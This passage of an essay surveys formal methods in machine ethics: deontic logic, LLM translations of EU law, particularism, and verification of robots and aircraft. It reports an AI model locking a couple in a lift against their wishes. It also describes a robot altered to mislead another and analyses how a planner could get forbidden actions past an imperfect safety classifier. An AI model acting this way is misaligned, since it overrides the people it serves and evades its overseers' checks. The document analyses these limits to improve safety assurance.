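The full results are more mixed. The largest open model, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 53% to 77% with the same harness, well above GPT-5.2. Kimi K2, also open, rose from 8% to 23%. On the yes/no tax questions, five of the six open models improved and the sixth stayed level, while GPT-5.2 got slightly worse. Airline fees were the only task on which nearly all the open models did clearly worse with the harness, scoring 5% or less. Each attempt had to finish within ten minutes, and with this harness the open models ran out of time in a quarter of their attempts, compared with fewer than 2% for the others. Some of their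 losses may therefore reflect slow servers rather than bad reasoning.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger models have appeared since. If models can apply long rulebooks accurately by reading them, accuracy is a weak reason to translate the rules into logic. The case for translation then depends on being able to inspect the formal rules and prove things about them.

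### Finding the cases on which two translations differ

A benchmark comes with right answers, so researchers can tell when a program is wrong, but the designer of a new rulebook has no answers to check against. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) therefore compares several translations of the same rule with each other.

Suppose a designer says that the robot may enter if the patient has invited it or has fallen and is alone. One model might translate this as "invited, or both fallen and alone", and another as "alone, and either invited or fallen". Both versions use the same three facts, and someone skimming them might well think they are equivalent. A solver can check every combination of these facts and find that the versions differ only when the patient has invited the robot and is not alone. In that case, the first version lets the robot in and the second keeps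 it out. Whether the patient has fallen makes no difference, so the solver can leave that fact out of its report. The designer can then imagine a patient who has a visitor and asks the robot to bring tea, and see at once that the second version is wrong.

Vernie and Grabmair had each of nine language models translate ten provisions of European Union law, including parts of the GDPR and the AI Act, into trees of yes/no questions connected by "and", "or" and their negations. Another model matched the questions that expressed the same legal idea, and a solver searched for cases on which two trees gave different verdicts. Like the programs in DeonticBench, these trees contain no deontic operators, so "the practice is prohibited" is an ordinary statement at the top of the tree.

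Nine trees for each provision gave 360 pairs to compare, and 304 of these shared enough ideas for a meaningful comparison. About half of those 304 pairs disagreed on at least one case. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other models in 71% of its comparisons, and Qwen 3.5 did in 32%. This does not show that Gemini is less accurate, because the method does not assume that any of the translations is correct.

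The share of ideas matched between two trees was almost unrelated to the number of cases they disagreed on (rank correlation 0.09). A lawyer who checks only that an encoding mentions all the right concepts could therefore miss serious differences in how it connects them.

The matching step is a weak point because it relies on a language model and there is no accepted answer to test it against. The researchers could measure only whether a model repeated its own matches when rerun. Of the three models they tried, only Claude Opus 4.6 did so reliably on all three test provisions. The method also cannot detect a mistake that every translation shares.

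Some pairs of trees differed on far too many cases for anyone to read. The researchers grouped the cases by underlying cause, kept the simplest case in each group, and had a model turn it into a short story about a concrete situation. This left 148 stories for the ten provisions. A lawyer can judge these stories without reading any logic.

In one of the stories, an AI system uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Eight models split evenly on whether Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits it. Legal commentators disagree on the same point, so the split was not simply due to misreading the text. Horner and colleagues note that in some legal systems only a court can give a provision its authentic interpretation, and only when a case depends on it. Until then, anyone who encodes the article has to choose a reading, and should record the choice next to the rule so that a lawyer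 can find and change it.

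## Whether moral norms can be captured in formal rules

Most moral norms have no official text, so anyone who formalizes one has to choose its wording as well as its logic. Lawyers who disagree about Article 5 of the AI Act are at least interpreting the same text. Suppose the care robot's designers want to add a fifth norm, that the robot must not deceive the patient. Almost everyone accepts this norm, but it is hard to word precisely.

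### One norm in three versions

For any sentence q, let S q mean "the robot tells the patient that q", let B q mean "the robot believes that q", and let M q mean "the robot acts in order to make the patient believe that q". The designers might try these formulas:

1. F(S q and not-q): the robot must not tell the patient anything false.
2. F(S q and B not-q): the robot must not tell the patient anything it believes to be false.
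3. F(M q and B not-q): the robot must not try to make the patient believe anything that it believes to be false.

Version 1 forbids honest mistakes. If a broken thermometer leads the robot to report a normal temperature, the robot has told the patient something false without deceiving him. Version 2 allows honest mistakes, but it also allows misleading truths. If the robot has put a sedative in the patient's tea and he asks what is in it, the robot can truthfully answer that it contains milk and sugar, without mentioning the sedative.

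Version 3 forbids that answer, because the robot gives it to make the patient believe the tea contains no drug. But version 3 is too strict, because it also forbids bluffing in a card game the patient has asked to play. It is also too weak. If the designers gave the robot an affectionate voice, the patient may come to believe the robot is fond of him. The robot is not trying to make him believe this, so it has not violated version 3, although many people would say somebody has deceived him.

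The designers could add an exception for games in which players mislead each other. Suppose the patient feels chest pain during the game and asks whether his pulse is normal. The game is still going on, so the exception lets the robot lie to him. The designers can limit the exception to statements about the cards, but that rule may need exceptions too.

### Reasons that change from case to case

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny that morality is a matter of principles. Their main argument, applied to formal rules, is this:

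1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or may not count at all.
2. A rule gives a feature the same significance wherever it occurs.
3. So no finite set of rules gives the right verdict in every case.

Premise 1 is known as holism about reasons. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its being funny is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason if the remark is also offensive. Similarly, the fact that a statement would mislead the patient counts against making it at breakfast, but may count in its favour during a card game, where bluffing is part of the fun.

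Horty's reply, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), applies default logic to Dancy's argument. Default rules do not fit premise 2, because a default supplies a reason only if nothing excludes it, and other defaults can exclude it. Two defaults are enough for the card game:

- d1: if a statement would mislead the patient, do not make it.
- d2: if the statement is a move in a game, disregard d1.

At breakfast only rule d1 applies, but during the game rule d2 removes d1 from consideration. The same feature is a reason in one case and not in the other under the same rules, so holism is compatible with a finite set of rules. Dancy objected that any principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents". That may trouble a philosopher who wants to explain morality, but a designer can use an accidental rule if it gives the right answers.

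The open-ended list of exceptions is a more serious problem for Horty's reply. John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) argues that however carefully people draw up a moral code, applying it mechanically will strike them as wrong in some cases. This need not mean that they have changed their minds, because their moral outlook may never have fitted any formula. For example, d2 needs an exception for the question about the patient's pulse. Default logic determines what follows from a list of defaults and exceptions, but someone has to write the list. Horty's reply therefore answers the argument from holism but not McDowell's.

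McDowell thinks people resist his conclusion because they assume that judging consistently means following a rule one could state. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone told to keep adding 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008. The earlier answers were all correct, but they had not shown which rule the person was following. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, our confidence that we will continue in the same way rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what. Moral judgement could then be consistent without following a formula.

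This argument shows at most that moral judgement does not need a formula. A formula could still exist, as it does for adding 2, which programs do perfectly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an argument seems to make particularism true wherever people apply concepts, so it identifies nothing special about ethics. The case against moral codes therefore depends mostly on counterexamples, like those to the deception norm.

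Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the list of exceptions must be finite. People with good moral judgement can handle cases unlike any they have met before, which McKeever and Ridge think is possible only if a finite number of features can act as reasons and a finite number of others can strengthen or cancel them. The fact that wise people do not consult rules is weak evidence against such a list, since people can also tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Not all philosophers accept this argument. Even if it is sound and a finite list exists, people may be unable to write it down.

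Richard Holton takes a position in between, on which "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. "That's it" means that no other moral principle overrides this one, given the facts. Provers for defeasible logic do something similar when they check for counter-rules before drawing a conclusion. But a prover checks only the rules in its own theory, whereas Holton's clause covers every moral principle. Holton also holds that no finite set of principles explains all the moral truths. A program can therefore wrongly conclude that nothing overrides its rule, because the overriding principle was never written down.

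Another option is to let the agent add exceptions to the list as it learns. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, build Horty's defaults into a learning agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The agent ought to wait if someone is on the bridge, because it would otherwise push them into the water, and it ought to rescue anyone who is drowning. Sometimes a person on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person. If the agent handles such a case wrongly, a "moral judge", who can be a human, tells it what it should have done and why, and the agent revises its rules and their ranking. Baum and colleagues had not yet evaluated the design. It does not require anyone to foresee every exception, but the agent learns an exception only after getting a case wrong. Mistakes in a simulation do little harm, but a robot that learned about chest pains this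 way at a patient's home could let the patient die before it was corrected.

### Words that need judgement

Even a complete list of exceptions would have to use words, and many words have unclear boundaries. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. This feature of language, called open texture, gives rise to another argument against formal rules:

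1. Moral and legal rules use general words.
2. In borderline cases, neither the rule nor the meaning of the word settles whether it applies.
3. A proof needs a premise that says whether the word applies.
4. So in borderline cases, someone has to make the decision before the proof can start.

Norm 4 requires the care robot to enter if the patient has fallen. Suppose he got down on the floor to look for a slipper and cannot get up. He needs help, but it is not clear that he has fallen.

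Fuller (1958) argued in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined two men arrested under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One had dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. The law is obviously aimed at people like the second man, but only the first was asleep. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. One example cannot establish so general a claim, but it should worry engineers, because a robot that detected sleep perfectly and applied the rule literally would report the passenger and not the man with the blanket.

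Constitutive norms are part of the answer. If the designers add that a patient who is on the floor and cannot get up counts as having fallen, the program can handle the slipper case. Decisions about individual cases can also settle other cases. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) explain this with Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle because it can reach speeds that endanger pedestrians, although people ride it for recreation. The ruling ranks danger above recreation, so a later court must also count a motor scooter as a vehicle if it is dangerously fast. It must not count a child's tricycle, because there is no reason to ban one. An ambulance raises a consideration no court has weighed yet, so the next court may decide either way.

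Heydari and Leowald expect the number of undecided cases to shrink as precedents accumulate. That seems likely for familiar kinds of case, but a new kind can always raise a new consideration. Someone also has to judge whether the scooter is dangerously fast.

If nobody has decided what a word covers, a program can work out the consequences of each reading. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a tool that does this for the difference between robbery and snatch theft, which depends on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body. The program gives a separate answer for each degree of attachment. If a photograph shows a gap between a handbag and the victim's waist, the user can add this evidence to exclude some answers. Comparing the remaining answers shows whether the vague word affects the verdict.

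The designers can also let a person or a learned classifier decide whether the word applies. The robot could send a nurse a picture of the patient on the floor, or ask a language model whether he has fallen. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), the best models' judgements about whether a legal term applies correlate to some extent with people's, but the models sometimes give implausible yes-or-no answers.

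*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's actions depended on how it interpreted the word "harm". The researchers asked GPT-4, an older model, to operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. They told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. Later, under the same laws, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

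In a test on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, He and colleagues found that revising ambiguous rules and specifying how to interpret the rules each made a panel of interpreters more consistent. Consistency is useful, but a panel can also agree on a bad reading of a word like "harm".

All these replies reduce what a proof can guarantee. Heydari and Leowald accept this. For matters that leave no room for interpretation, such as calculating a deadline, they want a program to prove the result. For the rest, they want it to prove only that an argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the ones before. The care robot can prove that it ought to enter if the patient has fallen, but not that he has fallen. Using a classifier has the further drawback that people cannot inspect its judgement as they can a written norm.

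### Disagreement about the logic

Even if the designers have settled the exceptions and defined every word, they still need a logic to draw conclusions from the norms. Every deontic logic makes assumptions about closure, detachment and conflicts between duties, and experts disagree about all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes axiom K, the no-conflict axiom and necessitation as open to dispute. The robot's verdicts may therefore depend on assumptions that many experts reject and that its designers may not have noticed.

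Version 1 of the deception norm shows how this can happen. F(S q and not-q) is equivalent to O(S q → q). Let h stand for "the house is on fire". During a fire, the robot ought to tell the patient, so O S h is true. From O(S h → h) and O S h, axiom K gives O h, which means the house ought to be on fire. If the robot's planner adopted this as a goal, the robot would have a reason not to put the fire out.

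The usual reply is to vary the logic, as LogiKEy allows, and see which verdicts stay the same:

| Logic | Ought the robot to report the fire? | Ought the house to be on fire? |
|---|---|---|
| SDL | yes | yes |
| Simple-minded output | yes | yes |
| Neighbourhood semantics | yes | no |
| Defeasible deontic logic | yes | no |

Neighbourhood semantics avoids the absurd conclusion if only the two norms are on the list of obligations, because K does not hold there. Defeasible deontic logic avoids it because the conclusion of a rule must be a simple statement or its negation. The designers therefore have to write the norm as not-h ⇒O not-S h, which forbids saying that the house is on fire when it is not, and which does not apply during a fire. Moving the condition outside the O in the same way also removes the absurd conclusion from the other logics. The comparison therefore shows that the original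 formula was badly written, and the designers can correct it without deciding whether K is true.

The logics can all agree on a wrong verdict, since they all start from the same norms. The method also helps designers least when the logics disagree, which is when they most need help. Designers can use it to discover that Hansson's logic and defeasible deontic logic disagree about what the robot ought to do after entering the bedroom for no reason, but not to determine which logic is right.

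### Norms that are vague on purpose

A hospital might tell its robots not to disturb patients at unreasonable hours. If a programmer encodes this as a ban on visits between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., the robots will be following a different rule. This suggests an argument that formalization distorts norms even when the programmer makes no mistakes:

1. People who write norms often choose vague words deliberately.
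2. A formal rule has to replace vague words with definite conditions.
3. So formalizing a norm changes it, and gives the programmer a decision that its authors left to someone else.

Some researchers explain that vague wording helps lawmakers agree on a statute, because each can favour a different reading, and that it leaves room for changing circumstances. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) adds that legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to leave decisions to the courts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts Hart's view that judges need some discretion because nobody can specify in advance what to do in every future situation.

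Premise 2 is too strong. A formula can contain a letter that stands for "the hour is unreasonable", and a nurse can tell the robot whether it is true. This preserves the norm's vagueness, but the robot then has to ask the nurse before each visit.

Designers who fix the hours can reply that people can dispute and correct a rule once someone has stated it. Heydari and Leowald give the example of Catala, a programming language for legislation. Formalizing the rules for French family benefits helped uncover a bug in the official software, which had departed from the legislators' intent on some fine distinctions. The official program had already given the law a definite meaning, but the mistake became visible only through formalization. A nurse who applies the rule about unreasonable hours also has to decide each night what it means, usually without leaving a record.

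Vagueness can also be a flaw. He and his colleagues point out that American courts can strike down laws that are too vague to guide people's behaviour.

However, a rule no longer constrains designers if they can correct it in any way they like. According to the legal theorists Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson, judges who modify an earlier rule may only narrow it by adding restrictions, and the new rule must still support the decisions in the cases that relied on the old one. Suppose the designers have already ruled that the robot's answer about the tea was deceptive. An exception for bluffing at cards meets both conditions, because it narrows the norm and still forbids the answer about the tea. Restricting the norm to written statements would fail the second condition, because the robot spoke that answer. A program can test the second condition by running the new rule on all the old cases.

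Correcting a rule also depends on people noticing it and having the power to change it. For example, a patient whom the robot wakes at 7:01 every morning may never learn that a programmer chose the time.

### All of morality or one agreed code

Particularism and uncodifiability are strongest as objections to attempts to write rules that give the right verdict in every possible situation. Nobody has written such rules, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify that they had, because proving the rules complete would require a complete formal statement of morality to compare them with.

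Most designers want only a limited set of rules, such as a few dozen for a robot that delivers medicine in one hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. In its example, "buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice for an investor. The hospital robot's rules only have to be a good guide. They can be useful even if particularists are right that no set of principles explains all of morality.

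Some particularists also object to using moral principles as guides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls them "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need, and warns that using them might lead to moral error. This objection applies to people who judge well without rules, but a machine whose judgement is worse than its rules may do better by following them.

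A narrow code is easier to write because its authors have fewer exceptions to consider and can define words for one setting. But people who agree on a sentence may still disagree about how it applies to cases, as the trained coders did when they encoded the same sections of a statute. Agreement also doesn't make a code good, since a hospital's staff could all accept the harsh code that leads to ending life support. And a code that lists only duties can't specify when a robot should do more than its duty.

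The limits of a narrow code are also hard to enforce. Suppose the delivery robot finds a visitor lying unconscious in a corridor. Its rules require it to avoid obstacles and deliver medicine on time, so it drives around the visitor without breaking any rules. To stop, it would have to recognize that its designers had not considered this situation. They could tell it to call a person whenever it meets something its rules do not mention, but almost every situation includes something like that, and the robot would have to judge which omissions matter.

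## What formal verification shows about behaviour

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. The model is a simplified description of the system and its surroundings, and the property is a formula. Engineers could prove that the delivery robot keeps all its rules, and the proof would still be valid if the robot drove around the unconscious visitor. The proof applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate.

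Model checking, the most popular method, searches every state that the model can reach. Take a model of the care robot with three yes-or-no facts: whether the patient is on the floor, whether he has invited the robot in, and whether the robot is in the bedroom. The property to check might be that whenever the robot is in the bedroom without an invitation, the patient is on the floor. Suppose that in this model the patient can fall, the robot can enter and a nurse can help the patient up. The checker then finds a state where the patient is standing again and the uninvited robot is still in the bedroom. The property fails, and the checker lists the steps that led to that state. An engineer who meant to forbid only entering can see that the formula also forbids staying after the patient is helped up.

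The formula in this example contains no obligation operator O. A deontic logic can determine which states are acceptable, and the model checker then tests whether every reachable state is acceptable.

### Ethical choices in an unmanned aircraft

The best-known proof of this kind in machine ethics concerns an unmanned civilian aircraft. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved that the program controlling the aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same team, describes a prototype in detail.

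In normal flight, the prototype follows fixed plans that obey the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the plan it tried has failed, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and each concern has a numerical rank that is higher for worse violations. The prototype compares the plans by their worst violations first.

In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The program turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

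| Plan | Concerns it might violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | the rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | avoiding other aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | staying above 500 feet (2), avoiding objects on the ground (3), avoiding other aircraft (4) |

The program turns left. When the intruder matches that turn as well, it returns to base.

Dennis and colleagues checked four formulas, one for each concern. The formula about other aircraft holds if, whenever the program believes its chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, it also believes that every untried plan carries the same risk. The model let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so the checker covered every order in which the program might try the plans. The checker explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds per formula.

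All four formulas hold, but they don't quite establish that the program picks the best plan. If it had chosen the emergency landing after the left turn failed, they would still hold, because the only alternative, returning to base, also risks hitting an aircraft. Yet the landing is the worse plan. Dennis and colleagues note that further formulas of the same kind can rule out such choices.

The proof also depends on several assumptions:

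- The fixed plans for normal flight are already ethical. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, explain that separate testing or verification was supposed to guarantee this.
- The planner offers the right plans and labels them correctly. In the prototype, programmers wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand.
- The aircraft is always in exactly one known context, such as taxiing or landing.
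- The ranking of concerns is right.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield proved a similar result for a version of Winfield's consequence engine: if the robot selects an action that it predicts will end with the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. This property concerns one choice at a time, so a robot that dithers between two people, as Winfield's sometimes did, could satisfy a similar property at every step.

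It is unclear how far the method scales. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) cites work by Dennis and others in which verifying four properties of an unmanned aircraft took four days, and adds that model checkers cannot yet handle changing situations in real time.

### Checking fairness in recorded decisions

A different approach checks what a system has already done. Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, add operators such as "always" and "eventually" to standard deontic logic (SDL). They tested five properties on data from a loan system and five on data from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Using Z3, an automated solver, they found that the loan data satisfied three of its five properties and the COMPAS data two. They conclude that neither system is ethical.

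The formulas do not support that conclusion. Let d stand for "the system approves the loan" and w for "the applicant is a woman".

| Intended rule | Formula | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system must decide every application | O(d or not-d) | nothing, because "d or not-d" is a tautology |
| The system must not base decisions on gender | not-P(w → d) | every applicant ought to be a woman whose loan is refused |

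The second row follows from the definitions. Not-P(w → d) is the same as O not-(w → d), and w → d is false only if w is true and d is false. The COMPAS formula against labelling people by race has the same form, so it requires every defendant to be African-American and not labelled a likely reoffender. The material conditional causes this result, as it did in Singh's version of Kant's test.

Another property requires the loan system to treat applicants with similar incomes and credit scores alike. This is sensible, but any fixed cut-off can violate it, because applicants just above and just below the cut-off are similar but get different decisions. Priya T.V. and Rao interpret the violation as a gender disparity, although gender does not appear in the formula. The data also satisfy the requirement that rejected applicants may appeal, but only because the published algorithm defines "may appeal"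 as "was rejected".

Priya T.V. and Rao state that they checked recorded decisions, not the inside of either system, and that their results are not claims about deployed systems. Better formulas would have the same limit, because records can show that a system treated men and women differently but not what it considered in doing so. The method is spreading despite this limit. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses deontic temporal logic to write rules for research that infers people's mental health from their financial data.

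### Formal Raising

Both approaches check a system after it is built. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using formal properties during training as well. A reasoner would compare possible actions and turn the results into examples and feedback for the learning system. So far they have built only the reasoner, a short C program.

Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program counts how many properties each action violates at the highest priority, and moves down a level if the counts are equal. For example, if an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth endangers a life and lying does not. The program therefore chooses the lie, but still records it as a violation of truthfulness. Nobody has to write an exception for attackers. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that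 its rules do not decide between them.

The program rejects any action that violates a strict property if it has an alternative that doesn't. In the published example, non-discrimination is strict and protecting life is not, so the program would let someone die if the only way to save them used a discriminatory criterion. Drechsler and Plump present this ordering only as an illustration, but a proof that the program follows the ordering would be just as valid if a hospital used it.

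Formal verification guarantees a program's behaviour only relative to the chosen specification and world model. The program receives facts such as "this action manipulates the user" as ready-made yes-or-no values. If whatever supplies those values misclassifies emotional pressure as honest advice, the program approves the manipulation even though its inferences are valid.

### From a proof to what the machine does

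A proof supports a prediction about a machine's conduct only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The formula expresses what people meant.
2. Sensors and classifiers report its terms correctly.
3. The model fits the world.
4. The verified part really decides what the machine does.
5. Nothing changes the program afterwards.

The aircraft paper contains an example of how a formula can go wrong. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. If it turns left, it may damage itself and some runway lights. If it turns right, it may damage itself and hit a member of staff. If it carries on, it may hit a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the worst violation and damage to the aircraft itself as the least serious, but the printed code reverses the ranks, so a program that followed it would carry on towards the manned aircraft. This may be only a misprint,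 since the paper reports that the program turned left. But a proof that the program obeys its ranking would succeed with either version. Likewise, a proof that a program follows an encoded statute can succeed even if the encoding misstates the law.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) argues that collecting values from stakeholders is not enough to guarantee that a machine's ethics are correct, and that researchers need a more systematic account of which properties to prove.

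Perception is a separate problem. The designers of the ethical governor assumed that targets would be identified accurately. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that corrects a machine's actions when they depart from its norms, but the filter uses an estimate of the machine's situation to calculate that departure. If the estimate is wrong, the filter can report full compliance while the machine is violating a norm.

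It is easiest to judge how well a model fits the world when researchers state the model's limits. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, check a drone's mission against every arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones within set bounds. If the solver finds no arrangement that causes a failure, the mission is correct for all of them, which no number of simulated flights could establish. But the result does not apply if the real site has more obstacles than the model allows.

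Even a correct ethical component may not fully control what the system does. The aircraft program can only choose among the routes that the planner offers, so if the planner leaves out a safe route, the program can pick a dangerous one without violating the verified property. The filter proposed by Batzorig and colleagues weighs the norm against staying close to the original action. Suppose a robot wants to move at 3 km/h where the limit is 2 km/h. The filter minimizes the square of the change in speed plus a weight times the excess over the limit. With a weight of 1, it chooses 2.5 km/h, which still breaks the limit.

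Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how easily someone could change an ethical robot. One small humanoid robot stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons, and a second robot knew which was correct. The second robot predicted where the first was heading and pointed out the correct button if necessary. A very small change to the program made the second robot compete for the reward instead, and a similar change made it mislead the first into choosing wrongly, since a robot needs the same ability to predict what will help someone whether it is helping or harming them.

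A proof about a robot's program does not apply once someone alters that program. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their rules with a secure server before they can operate, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that preventing such misuse requires laws as well as engineering.

### A perfect filter with an imperfect classifier

Suppose engineers have proved that a robot's filter blocks every action its classifier marks as forbidden, but the classifier misses 2% of forbidden actions. The filter then lets through 2% of the forbidden actions the robot proposes. If the robot proposes 50 forbidden actions a day, it will commit one violation a day on average.

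If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n forbidden proposals is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Forbidden proposals | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 35 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 500 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The proof contributes something, because without the filter all 500 forbidden actions in the last row would have gone ahead. But getting fewer than ten violations requires improving the classifier or making the machine propose fewer forbidden actions.

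In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that fails to recognize one patient's bedroom as private may fail every night. At the measured miss rate of 2%, a planner that tries a different forbidden action after each block is more likely than not to get one through within 35 attempts. If training rewards the actions that get through, the machine may learn to propose the kinds that the classifier misses, and the miss rate will then be higher than the 2% measured beforehand.

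### The case for provable safety

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger part in AI safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people can control very powerful AI only if it provably meets human requirements. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that provides a checkable guarantee relative to that model.

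In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a way to apply formal verification to learned systems. A neural network learns to add numbers, an automated method extracts the learned procedure as ordinary computer code, and a verifier proves that the code works for all numbers, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example but thinks it shows that the approach is not impossible. He would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative safety bound, just as companies may not sell drugs without one. The comparison supports requiring a bound more than it supports requiring a proof, because drug companies establish their bounds with clinical trials.

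Critics object that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive the effects of a powerful AI, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim. Defenders reply that past difficulties are a poor guide, because AI is becoming much better at mathematics and the threats are becoming more serious.

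The part of this reply about mathematics has turned out to be correct. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean. If AI can prove theorems like this, finding proofs should be a much smaller obstacle to verifying machines than it was.

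For the norms in machine ethics, specification and modelling now look harder than proof, and perhaps they always were. The aircraft proofs took less than half a minute each on an ordinary computer. A stronger prover would not have detected that the loan formula requires every applicant to be a woman. There is no agreed formal version of "do not deceive the patient", whereas VP ≠ VNP was a precise statement before anyone proved it.

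AI may help with specification too. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could translate written policies into candidate properties, which software would check for consistency and human experts would approve. A prover could also derive a formula's strangest consequences and show them to the formula's author, which would have exposed the mistake in the loan formula. Better proofs seem less likely to help validate a model of the world, since people have to compare the model with observations. The 2026 work on drones and on Formal Raising therefore restricts its guarantees to the modelled situations.

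### Evidence about language models

The aircraft program stores its ranking of concerns as data and uses it to select a plan. A trained language model has no comparable rule that produces its actions. Its output comes from calculations on billions of numbers set in training, and a rule in its instructions is one more piece of text that affects the result. A formula like the one about other aircraft therefore has nothing in the model to refer to.

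Small learning agents are easier to verify than language models because researchers can list the action an agent takes in each state. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose a logic that lets designers compare what such an agent ought to do with what it does, and then modify its policy to remove any conflict. Researchers cannot make such a list for a language model that can receive any text. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internal workings of an arbitrary language model with current techniques.

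The main alternative to proof is testing, which has the advantage that it can cover the complete machine, including its sensors and any part that the engineers forgot to model. But it covers only a sample of situations. If a machine follows a rule in 300 independent tests, one can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule in less than about 1% of such situations. Lowering that figure to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

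Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations where people will use the model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of the company's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might therefore follow a rule in every test but break it in a situation the tests left out.

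Asking models about their conduct takes less effort but provides weaker evidence. Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026) presents a study by Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt, who gave nine AI models questions adapted from a classic survey on why people obey the law. When asked about tasks that AI models perform, all nine reported near-complete compliance. Some expressed a strong sense of obligation to obey the law, while others were more neutral. The study did not compare these answers with what the models do.

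Proofs can still apply to the software around a language model. Drechsler and Plump recommend specifying the model's tool calls, its memory operations and the decisions most important for safety. For example, engineers could prove that a checker never lets a care robot's language model open the medicine cabinet without a nurse's code, whatever the model writes. The norm against deception is harder to enforce this way because someone has to judge whether a true answer is misleading. If the judge is another language model, its error rate limits the guarantee.
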